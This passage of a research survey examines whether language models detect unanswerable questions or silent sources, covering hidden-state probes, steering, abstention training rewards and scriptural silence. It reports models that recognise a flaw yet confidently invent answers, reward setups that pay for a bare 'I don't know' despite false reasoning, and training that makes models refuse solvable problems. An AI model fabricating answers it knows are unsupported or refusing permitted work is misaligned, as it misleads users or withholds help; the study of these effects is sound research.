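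Wagner trained equally simple readouts on two kinds of input. One was the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer and from how widely it spread its bets on the first word. The other was the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These are the AUROCs:

| Readout | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
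|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, right vs wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, answerable vs unanswerable | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, right vs wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerable vs unanswerable | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On a standardised scale, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so it hardly distinguished wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The answerability score from its hidden state was almost the same for questions Gemma got right (0.90 on average) and wrong (0.86), but averaged −0.90 for unanswerable ones.

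The training labels might have produced this pattern, because they put right and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore retrained the probe without the wrongly answered questions. The retrained probe still separated those questions from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 for every model.

### How much of the signal is wording

Those numbers don't by themselves show that models can tell their own ignorance from a question's lack of an answer. Wagner also trained a classifier that used no language model and only counted the words in each question, and it reached 0.87. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in vocabulary, so a probe can achieve most of its score by detecting the type of question.

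This also weakens the comparison between the second and third groups. Trivia questions a model gets wrong are worded much like those it gets right, so a word counter would also tend to group them together. Leaving the wrong answers out of the training data doesn't solve this problem.

Some of the signal seems to go beyond vocabulary. Wagner wrote ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries, and Gemma's SelfAware probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. However, Gemma's confidence alone reached 0.90 on the country questions, so detecting an invented country didn't require a probe.

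CREPE is a harder test because its questions with and without false premises come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner used 500 of each:

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Trained readout of confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
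| Difference of means on CREPE | 0.74–0.78 |

(The last method takes the average hidden state for one group, subtracts the average for the other, and uses the result as the weights.)

Word counts do much worse on CREPE, and the hidden states still do better than anything in the models' written output. But with an AUROC of 0.71, the probe ranks nearly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. CREPE's answers are also too long to grade automatically, so Wagner couldn't sort them into right and wrong. The comparison relevant to ignorance is therefore available only for SelfAware, where wording is the bigger problem.

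Nor are these questions on which sources are silent, since the facts that refute a false premise are usually in print.

### Telling models to check the premise

Even if a model carries some information about false premises, telling it to point them out may not make it use that information. Wagner tested two of the models on 120 CREPE questions with a false premise and 120 without, both with and without an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without the instruction, neither model openly challenged any premise. With it, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

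Using the probe to decide when to give the instruction worked better. Wagner gave it only for the 35% of questions that looked most suspect:

| Policy | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound ones challenged | Qwen: false premises challenged | Qwen: sound ones challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always instruct | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Instruct at random | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Instruct when the probe is suspicious | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

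Wagner overstates the improvement by describing it as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. With equal numbers of sound and false premises, the share of Llama's challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, but Llama then left more than half of the false premises unchallenged.

A model that challenges the right premise can still give a wrong correction. When given the instruction on every question, Llama gave a correction that matched CREPE's on 47% of the false-premise questions, and Qwen did so on 61%, according to an automatic comparison. The comparison missed some good paraphrases, but other replies replaced one false statement with another.

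### Passages that lack the answer

Experiments that give the model a passage without the answer come closer to the case where every source is silent. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0 and two similar datasets. It used F1, the measure also used in AbsenceBench, to score how well the models' replies and linear probes identified the unanswerable questions.

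The probes scored between 76 and 90, while the replies scored between 6 and 46. Flan-T5 shows the contrast most clearly. On questions from Google users, its replies scored 6 and the probe 86. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the replies jumped to 86 and the probe stayed where it was. The information had been there all along, and the model had lacked a reason to use it. (The hint had a cost, because scores on answerable questions fell by about 8% on average.)

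A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Slobodkin and colleagues also removed the part of the hidden state that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, the F1 of the replies fell from 50 to 31, so the model had used that part to some extent.

What these probes detect is still uncertain. Slobodkin and colleagues compared them with probes on the model's first layer, which holds no information about the rest of the text. Unlike a comparison with Wagner's word counts, this one can't rule out that the probes detect clues in the wording. In the two datasets other than SQuAD, the unanswerable examples were made by replacing the right paragraph with a similar one, so a probe might also be responding to a poor match between question and passage.

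If a probe relied only on the quirks of one dataset, it should fail on another. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested this with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four sets of passages, one of which uses specially written documents so that the models couldn't answer from memory. An ordinary classifier caught about 30% fewer unanswerable questions on new sets than on the one it was trained on, while a difference of means caught only 7% fewer. The weights from passages also worked on SelfAware, with F1 scores of 71 to 79 after a new choice of cutoff, but the scores on CREPE were only 59 to 62.

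This is decent evidence that the probe detects something more general than one dataset's style. Lavi and colleagues read a sample of 100 and judged 26 of the labels to be wrong, so some of the remaining errors came from the labels rather than the probe.

Lavi and colleagues then added the difference of means to the hidden state as the model ran, a technique called steering that tests whether a signal affects behaviour. At the strongest setting, the models abstained on 97% of the unanswerable questions and 95% of the answerable ones. Subtracting it brought abstention down to 19% and 2%, respectively. The same difference that helped to detect a missing answer therefore also controlled abstention in general, whether or not the question could be answered. This is less surprising given that they had chosen it from many candidates because it most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

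These passages are all single texts that the model can read whole, and the experiments tested only whether they contain the answer. Neither study tested for a signal of the harder judgement in CROWN-QA, which was whether a missing fact means "no" or "unknown".

### Recognising a flaw and answering anyway

Some researchers have concluded that models recognise unanswerable questions but answer them anyway. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* supports this with problems in mathematics and code. It pairs each impossible problem with a solvable one of the same type and similar length, such as a division by zero with an ordinary division. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe distinguished the impossible problems from the solvable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. The probe did equally well on six models that had not yet gone through post-training, averaging 0.98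 on the mathematics, so the signal doesn't come from learning to refuse.

The paper attributes the wrong answers to a missing link between models' recognition of impossible problems and the way of refusing they learned in safety training. It compares the direction that marks impossible problems with the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.09.

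The signal influences behaviour in at least some models. Adding the direction made Mistral-7B treat solvable problems as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model answer impossible problems it had previously flagged. Of the four models the researchers steered, only Mistral responded strongly in every such test.

One reason to doubt that recognition is generally intact is that the probes scored well below their average on some kinds of question. In an earlier set of eight models, they were nearly perfect on division by zero, where the zero is explicit, but reached only 0.67 to 0.87 on undefined trigonometric values and 0.63 to 0.89 on code that calls a function the object doesn't have. The paper's two opening examples of confident wrong answers, cot(−540°) and a text operation on the number 1, belong to these two weaker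 categories, so in such cases the model may have missed the flaw.

Models also don't need the safety-refusal mechanism to object to a problem. In the steering experiments, they noted about half the time that the problem was invalid, without using the language of refusal. Low similarity to safety refusal therefore doesn't explain why they failed to object the other half of the time.

The results for passages were also weaker. On SQuAD questions, steering towards abstention raised the abstention rate by only 4 to 24 points. The researchers couldn't measure the opposite effect because the models so rarely abstained on unanswerable questions without steering.

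The gap between recognising that a question can't be answered and saying so is easier to see in reasoning models, because they write down their intermediate steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five of these models maths problems with missing or garbled conditions and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In one test, the Llama-based model did so on only 17% of the unanswerable problems. It made up the information it needed on 28%, and on the remaining 55% it was still reasoning when it reached the length limit.

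Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at points such as the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had run to the limit, the models could then correctly answer "I don't know". They could usually also explain why the problem was unanswerable when asked, but this is weaker evidence because the question reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

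Probes on the hidden states grew more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most models their accuracy exceeded 80% by the end. By then a model has often written that something is missing, as s1.1 did with the ladder, so a late probe may partly be detecting that remark.

### Acting on the signal

Liu and colleagues turned the probe into a remedy that requires no retraining of the model. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates whether the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts a message that information may be missing and that the model must not make assumptions, and it pushes the model to finish early. On 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, it had these effects:

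| Model | Abstained when it should, before | After | Right on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

These are large gains for a small loss of accuracy. The models' explanations also improved. For the Llama-based model, the share of unanswerable problems with a correct explanation rose from 14% to 53%. Both parts of the remedy contributed. That model abstained on 26% of the unanswerable problems without the inserted message, and on 43% without the early finish. Stopping a model early without telling it why also made it invent missing conditions more often.

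The probe had been trained on problems from the same collection. On a second collection of simpler word problems, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points, compared with 24 to 53 on the first. Maths problems are also unusually favourable cases, because the text has to contain everything needed for the solution. A model can stop when a problem doesn't give the length of a ladder, but someone who finds no godparent in one register still has to consider whether another source recorded the name.

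### Signals for unfamiliar names

When a model answers from memory, it has no passage to check and uses a different signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features indicate whether the model can recall facts about a named entity, such as an athlete or a film.

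Ferrando and colleagues found these features using the version of the model from before chat training, but changing them altered whether the chat version refused to answer. The researchers suggest that chat training put an existing mechanism to a new use. The features also disrupt the later parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer.

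Wagner found a similar signal for countries. On questions about capitals, a set of such features in Gemma separated countries the model knew poorly, such as the Comoros, from prominent ones with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for confidence. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.80. Any atlas gives the capital of the Comoros, so this signal reflects gaps in the model's knowledge. Wagner nevertheless counts it as a form of answerability, alongside SelfAware's philosophical questions. The two tests use different readouts, so they don't show that one signal covers both kinds of question.

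A signal based on familiar names could mislead a model about whether the sources are silent. Noah's name is very familiar, so the signal would favour answering a question about his wife's name, although Genesis doesn't give it. It would favour abstaining on a question about the name of Emzara's father, who is obscure, although Jubilees gives it. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be a simple explanation for why models confidently invent details about famous people.

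*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the right question, at least in its title. The study looked at points in a text where a small model is unsure of the next word and used a much larger model as the standard. If the larger model is confident, the small model's uncertainty counts as a lack of knowledge. The larger model would be confident after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but both models should be unsure after "Vänern is", because many continuations are possible.

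Probes on the small model predicted its kind of uncertainty with an AUROC above 0.9, and above 0.8 when they moved from Wikipedia articles to other material such as code. This is good evidence that models represent different kinds of uncertainty. But "unknowable" here means only that a larger model is unsure as well. That group would include a godparent's name that was lost when the register burned, as well as one that survives in an archive missing from both models' training data. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models lack knowledge too, which puts some knowable facts in the wrong group.

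### A test for silence

None of these studies tested whether a model's hidden states encode that a body of sources is silent on a question. The signals they found may reflect odd wording, a passage that doesn't fit the question, an impossible calculation or an unfamiliar name. Sources can be silent on a question whether or not any of these is present.

A direct test would need questions with similar wording and similarly familiar subjects that differ in whether the source gives the answer. "What does Genesis call Abraham's wife?" has an answer that any model should recall. "What does Genesis call Nahor's wife?" also has an answer (Milcah, in 11:29), but a small model might get it wrong. "What does Genesis call Noah's wife?" has no answer. The test would compare the last two questions, and only in models that get Nahor's wife wrong. Word counts alone would also have to fail to predict which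 of the same questions the source answers.

Three questions are far too few, and Noah's wife is a poor choice for the real test because the silence about her name is so well documented. The test would need hundreds of gaps that nobody has commented on, and someone would have to read the whole text to confirm them.

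## Training models to say that they cannot answer

Liu and colleagues' remedy leaves the model unchanged and intervenes when a probe gives a warning. Training changes the model, but it needs examples in which abstaining is the right reply. Researchers have taken these examples from questions the model gets wrong, from passages without the answer, and from questions that nobody can answer. The choice affects what an abstention means. It should indicate that the model lacks the knowledge if the examples came from the model's own mistakes, and that the passage lacks the answer if they came from incomplete passages.

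### Labels from the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) makes training items from ordinary questions with recorded answers. The model answers each question once, and a program checks the reply. Each training item contains the question, the recorded answer and the follow-up "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The item ends with "I am sure" if the model's own reply was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

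If the model replies that Nahor's wife was called Sarah, the training item gives the right name, Milcah, and ends with "I am unsure". Genesis does not name Noah's wife, so no such item could be written about her name, because there is no recorded answer to compare with the model's reply. The training data therefore uses "unsure" only for questions that have a recorded answer and that the model got wrong.

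A variant of R-Tuning measures consistency instead of correctness. The model answers each question ten times, and its uncertainty is

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten replies that give answer j. Ten identical replies give an uncertainty of 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest uncertainty get the label "unsure". This check needs no recorded answer, so it could include silent questions, but they would get the same label as forgotten facts.

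The labels also seem to reflect how hard a question is for models in general. In 13 of 15 comparisons, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on questions labelled "unsure", even though the labels came from other models.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, had the model answer each of 8,000 trivia questions several times. In their simplest method, a question counts as known if the share of right answers reaches a threshold. The model trains on one of its own right answers to each known question. For the other questions, it trains on a fixed apology that it can't provide an answer. Another method makes each attempt a separate training example, so if nine of ten attempts are right, the model trains on nine right answers and one apology.

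They also proposed a measure of needless abstention that, unlike the false-abstention rate, doesn't penalise honest admissions of ignorance. Their over-conservativeness score covers only questions that the model got right before the training, and gives the share on which it now abstains. A second measure, prudence, covers the questions that the model gets right neither before nor after training, and gives the share on which the trained model abstains. The two combine into

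honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

Suppose a model originally gets 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it abstains on 6 of those 60 and on 32 of the other 40, and gets the remaining 8 wrong. Its over-conservativeness is 10%, its prudence is 80%, and its honesty score is 0.85. A model that always abstains scores 0.5.

### Labels from passages that lack the answer

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) takes its labels from the documents, pairing each question with evidence that is either sufficient or insufficient. The model earns a reward for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient, but when the evidence is sufficient, the model has to accept it and answer correctly.

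One training item might pair "Who was Emzara's father?" with Jubilees 4:33, which names him, so the model should answer. Another might pair the same question with Genesis 7:13, which doesn't mention him, so the model should abstain. The label depends on whether the passage contains the answer, even if the model could answer without it.

Abstaining is the easier way to earn a reward, because it doesn't require finding the answer. A model can therefore learn to abstain whenever the evidence looks messy. The proposed remedy is to add irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence. If an item contains Jubilees 4:33 and several chapters of Genesis, the answer is still there and the model has to find it. According to the paper, a model trained on too few such items may answer poorly from noisy evidence even after its users disable abstention, because it has mostly practised abstaining.

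Other training schemes combine the two sources of labels. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses prompts that include retrieved passages to train models to refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer. Such a refusal could mean that the passages lack the answer or that the model failed to use them.

Even labels that depend only on the passage don't account for how complete it is. For example, if Anna Weber's name is missing from the airline's complete passenger list, the model can justifiably answer that she was not on the flight. But if the person labelling the data counts only facts that the passage states outright, they will label it "insufficient", and the model will learn under-closure, saying that it cannot answer when it can.

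### Labels from problems that nobody can solve

Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and a program rewards it if the final answer is right. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how this training affects abstention in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before the training and 8% after it. All four models abstained less, in some cases by more than 80%. These results are stronger evidence that rewarding correct answers discourages abstention than the small drops in the Tülu models on AbstentionBench.

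To get models to abstain again, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable. It could delete a condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something the problem doesn't mention, or remove the question. Liu and colleagues also used problems from the resulting collection, SUM, in their experiments with interrupted reasoning.

One original problem begins with consecutive whole numbers, starting from 1, on a blackboard. Somebody erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The SUM version leaves out that the numbers start from 1. A model with ordinary reinforcement training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on SUM correctly replied "I don't know", but its reasoning included the false claim that infinitely many sets of numbers would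 fit. Only four do: 1 to 69 without 7, 10 to 61 without 40, 18 to 52 without 21, and 27 to 44 without 37. The model is not penalized for the false claim because the reward depends only on the final "I don't know".

The model receives a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or abstaining on an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. Answering "I don't know" to a solvable problem therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, because the labels record whether the problem is solvable rather than whether the model knows the answer.

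The reward can still encourage abstention on hard problems. Let u be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, and p the model's chance of solving it if it is solvable. The expected reward is u for abstaining and (1 − u)p for answering. With u = 10% and p = 5%, these are 0.10 and 0.045, so a model that can't tell whether a hard problem is solvable gets more reward on average by abstaining, even though most such problems have a solution.

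Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement training. The first three rows give abstention on unanswerable questions, and the last two give accuracy on solvable ones:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
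| Word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| Competition maths (AMC 2023) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models needed only a small share of unsolvable training problems to learn to abstain. The smallest needed 30% before it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions. With larger shares, the models also answered fewer solvable problems correctly. Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems was 36% when no training problems were unsolvable and 25% when half were.

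The losses on competition problems fit the calculation above, since a small model is most likely to fail those problems. But that test has only 40 problems, so the differences are uncertain. Faulty labels may also have contributed. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems, about 13% were wrong, so training may sometimes have rewarded the model for abstaining on solvable problems.

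*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to reward models for reasoning efficiently. This suits cases like s1.1's long attempt at the ladder problem. The paper also reports that people recognised solvable maths problems more accurately than unsolvable ones, so spotting a missing condition may be the harder task for people too.

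### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining replies

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to say that it doesn't know, if abstentions and wrong answers receive different rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scoring as AA-Omniscience.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several replies to each question and compares their rewards:

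advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, with rewards of 0 and −1, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the model learns to prefer abstaining. If abstaining also received −1, both advantages would be zero. In a group with two right answers and one abstention, the abstention has a below-average reward, so it becomes less likely. The model thus learns to abstain on questions where its attempts fail and to answer where they succeed.

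Wei and colleagues trained two models on one question set, CRAG, and tested them on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. These are the average shares of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Retrieved documents | Before training: right / wrong | Two-value reward: right / wrong | Three-value reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 38% / 54% | 52% / 48% | 44% / 19% |
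| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32% / 53% | 37% / 63% | 31% / 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 39% / 47% | 48% / 50% | 38% / 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 23% / 61% | 29% / 71% | 19% / 13% |

Compared with the two-value reward, the three-value reward lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 29 to 58. For most purposes, that is an improvement. But compared with the untrained models, accuracy rose only for Llama with documents and fell by 1 to 4 points in the other three cases. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, the trained models still scored slightly below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

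Abstention training can reduce wrong answers in two ways. The model may withhold answers that would have been wrong, or it may answer more questions correctly. A fall in wrong answers therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at judging when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates the two effects. It compares methods at equal coverage, meaning that each answers the same share of questions, so that a method can't look better just by abstaining more. On CRAG with documents, Llama's wrong answers fell by 24 points, while its abstentions rose by 16 and its right answers by 8, so about a third of the fall corresponds to better answering.

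Developers can adjust the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers by changing the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues set it to −0.5, the same model got 58% of CRAG questions right and 27% wrong. With a reward of 0, it got 57% right and 19% wrong, and with +0.5, 51% right and 16% wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severe losses of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

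Wei and colleagues also tried adding R-Tuning's kind of label to the reward. Before training, they marked the questions that the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts, then gave it +1 for abstaining on them. With the three-value reward, this lowered Llama's average score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the labels going out of date as the model learns. If so, R-Tuning has the same weakness, because it labels every question before training.

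Three-value rewards can also fail by teaching a model to abstain every time. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, so abstaining earns the highest reward in the group. Once the model abstains in every reply, all rewards are equal, the advantages are zero, and it stops learning before it has found the right answers. Wei and colleagues' models avoided this. On a question where every source is silent, the same process would correctly lead the model to abstain, because no attempt could succeed. But the model would have learned only that its attempts fail, which is also what it learns about facts it has forgotten.

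### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had it give an answer y along with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence, but only 0.01 at 10%.

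If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. This doesn't hold for the logarithmic score, a common alternative. Under that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training would favor wrong answers in such cases.

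Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one, and a third with neither. Calibration error measures the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
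|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other sets. The calibration carried over only partly to other subjects, where the error was still large at 0.21.

The scoring compares the model's reply with the original answer, so a model that remembers that answer earns the full reward even when the paragraphs it is given don't contain it. Its confidence therefore estimates whether the answer is right, not whether the passage supports it, and the missing paragraphs don't teach it to recognize when a passage is silent. On a silent question, p is 0 for every answer, so an invented name with 0% confidence earns the maximum reward, which is zero. A reader would have a warning, but might take it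 to mean that the model has forgotten the name.

### Whether abstention carries over to other questions

Several methods seem to transfer well. Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on false premises, invented concepts and the unanswerable part of SelfAware. The trained models expressed uncertainty on 87% to 99% of these questions, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues' training on maths problems produced the SelfAware figures of 94% and 99% in the table above. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which rewards a model for abstaining and then clarifying why, also improved refusals on SelfAware and another question set that wasn't used in training.

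The R-Tuning and SUM figures come from questions that all call for abstention, so a model that abstained on everything would score 100%. Shi and colleagues conclude that their models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but all the solvable problems in their tests were in maths, so the models may instead have learned to decline anything that didn't look like a solvable maths problem.

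Wei and colleagues found that R-Tuning made Llama abstain on school maths problems that it could previously solve. They trained the model to reply "I don't know" to factual questions that it never got right. Before this training, Llama solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K and almost never abstained. Afterwards, it solved only 2% and abstained on 91%. When trained with the three-value reward instead, it solved 85% and abstained on 3%. R-Tuning's high refusal rates on unanswerable questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise them.

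Reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer better than supervised fine-tuning, though. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about dates and periods, then tested them on other subjects. Supervised fine-tuning partly carried over, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. The paper concludes that abstention is hard to generalise to new subjects.

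A model's ability to detect missing information may transfer to a new kind of question even if its cutoff for abstaining does not. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained small probes on top of an unchanged 7-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on one reasoning test ranked items with insufficient information above answerable ones on another test, with an AUROC of 0.93. Performance dropped because of how answers were chosen and how scores were turned into decisions. Lavi and colleagues likewise had to choose a new cutoff when they moved their probe from passages to SelfAware. A developer who trains abstention on one kind of question should therefore expect to readjust it for another, using both answerable and unanswerable questions.

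Successful transfer can even be a drawback when a model needs to distinguish questions that no source answers from questions whose answers it simply doesn't know. If a model learned to say "I am unsure" about facts it had forgotten, and then gives the same reply about the 2050 Olympics, it avoids a fabrication but gives the wrong reason for not answering. *Abstain-R1* comes closer to what is needed because it also trains the explanation that follows a refusal. *RefusalBench* shows that detecting a flaw and naming it are different skills, which is a reason to train and test that explanation separately.

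Training could teach a model to distinguish between an answer missing from a source and one it can't recall. It would check whether the source contains the answer and whether the model can recall it without the source. If the question asks for the name of a woman in Genesis, the reply "Genesis never names her" would earn a reward only if the name appears nowhere in the book. "I don't remember" would earn one if Genesis gives the name but the model's attempts to recall it fail.

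### What OpenAI's written rules ask for

Developers also publish rules describing the behaviour they want training to produce. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules on October 29, 2026. One of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

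That summary clearly covers cases where the model doesn't know the answer. It is less clear about cases where no source gives one, because a model could truthfully reply "I don't know" in both. Care, another of the five values, includes doing work that people can rely on. That is a reason for the model to give the more informative reply, that the sources are silent, when it can support it.

Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) considers the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Questions about the names of Noah's wife and Emzara's father would be more useful examples, because they can require different replies.

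## Tests on scripture and religious law

Scripture is the clearest case for testing whether a model can recognise that a text does not answer a question, because the text is fixed and people can check all of it. The Qur'an has 114 chapters, 6,236 verses and about 80,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, so specialists can read it through and establish that it does not answer a particular question.

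Checking whether a text is silent on a question still takes judgement. *TCE at Qur'an QA 2023 Shared Task* (ElKomy and Sarhan, 2024) reprints a question about whether the Qur'an refers to the body part that people use for reasoning. Specialists had matched it with four passages, all of which mention hearts. Someone who searched for "brain" would have found nothing and might have wrongly reported that the Qur'an is silent on the question.

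### What religious traditions infer from silence

Even people who agree that a scripture is silent may disagree about what follows. For example, the New Testament never describes a church service with musical instruments. Many Reformed churches follow the regulative principle, which allows in worship only what Scripture prescribes. The Westminster Confession, a Reformed statement of faith from the 1640s, includes this principle, and some churches that accept the Confession sing without an organ because of it. Lutherans and Anglicans usually follow the normative principle, which allows whatever Scripture does not forbid. Article 20 of the Church of England's Thirty-Nine Articles lets the church introduce ceremonies that don't contradict Scripture.

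Both principles treat Scripture as complete, but they differ on what it lists in full. Under the regulative principle, it lists every permitted element of worship, so any element it doesn't mention is forbidden. Under the normative principle, it lists every prohibition, so a practice it doesn't mention is allowed. Neither side answers "unknown", and a model can't infer from the text alone which list is complete.

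In Islamic law, most jurists presume that everyday things are permitted unless a source forbids them, so coffee can be lawful even though the Qur'an never mentions it. But they presume that acts of worship are forbidden unless a source authorizes them, so nobody may add a sixth obligatory daily prayer merely because no verse rules it out.

The schools of Islamic law also draw different conclusions from the same report. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of funeral prayers for someone who died elsewhere, which Muhammad performed for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The reports don't settle whether others may do the same, so the dispute is largely about who has to prove their case. The Maliki and Hanafi schools hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet, so others should not do it. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that others may, because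 anyone who claims a special privilege needs evidence for it.

The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic discussion, leaves some questions explicitly unresolved. One such question, in tractate Pesachim (10b), is whether someone clearing their home of leavened bread before Passover, as Jewish law requires, must hire a snake charmer to recover a loaf from a snake's mouth. The discussion ends with *teiku*, "let it stand". Later authorities developed default rules for such cases. In general, they rule strictly if the doubt concerns a biblical prohibition and leniently if it concerns a rabbinic one, and in disputes over money the claimant has to prove the claim.

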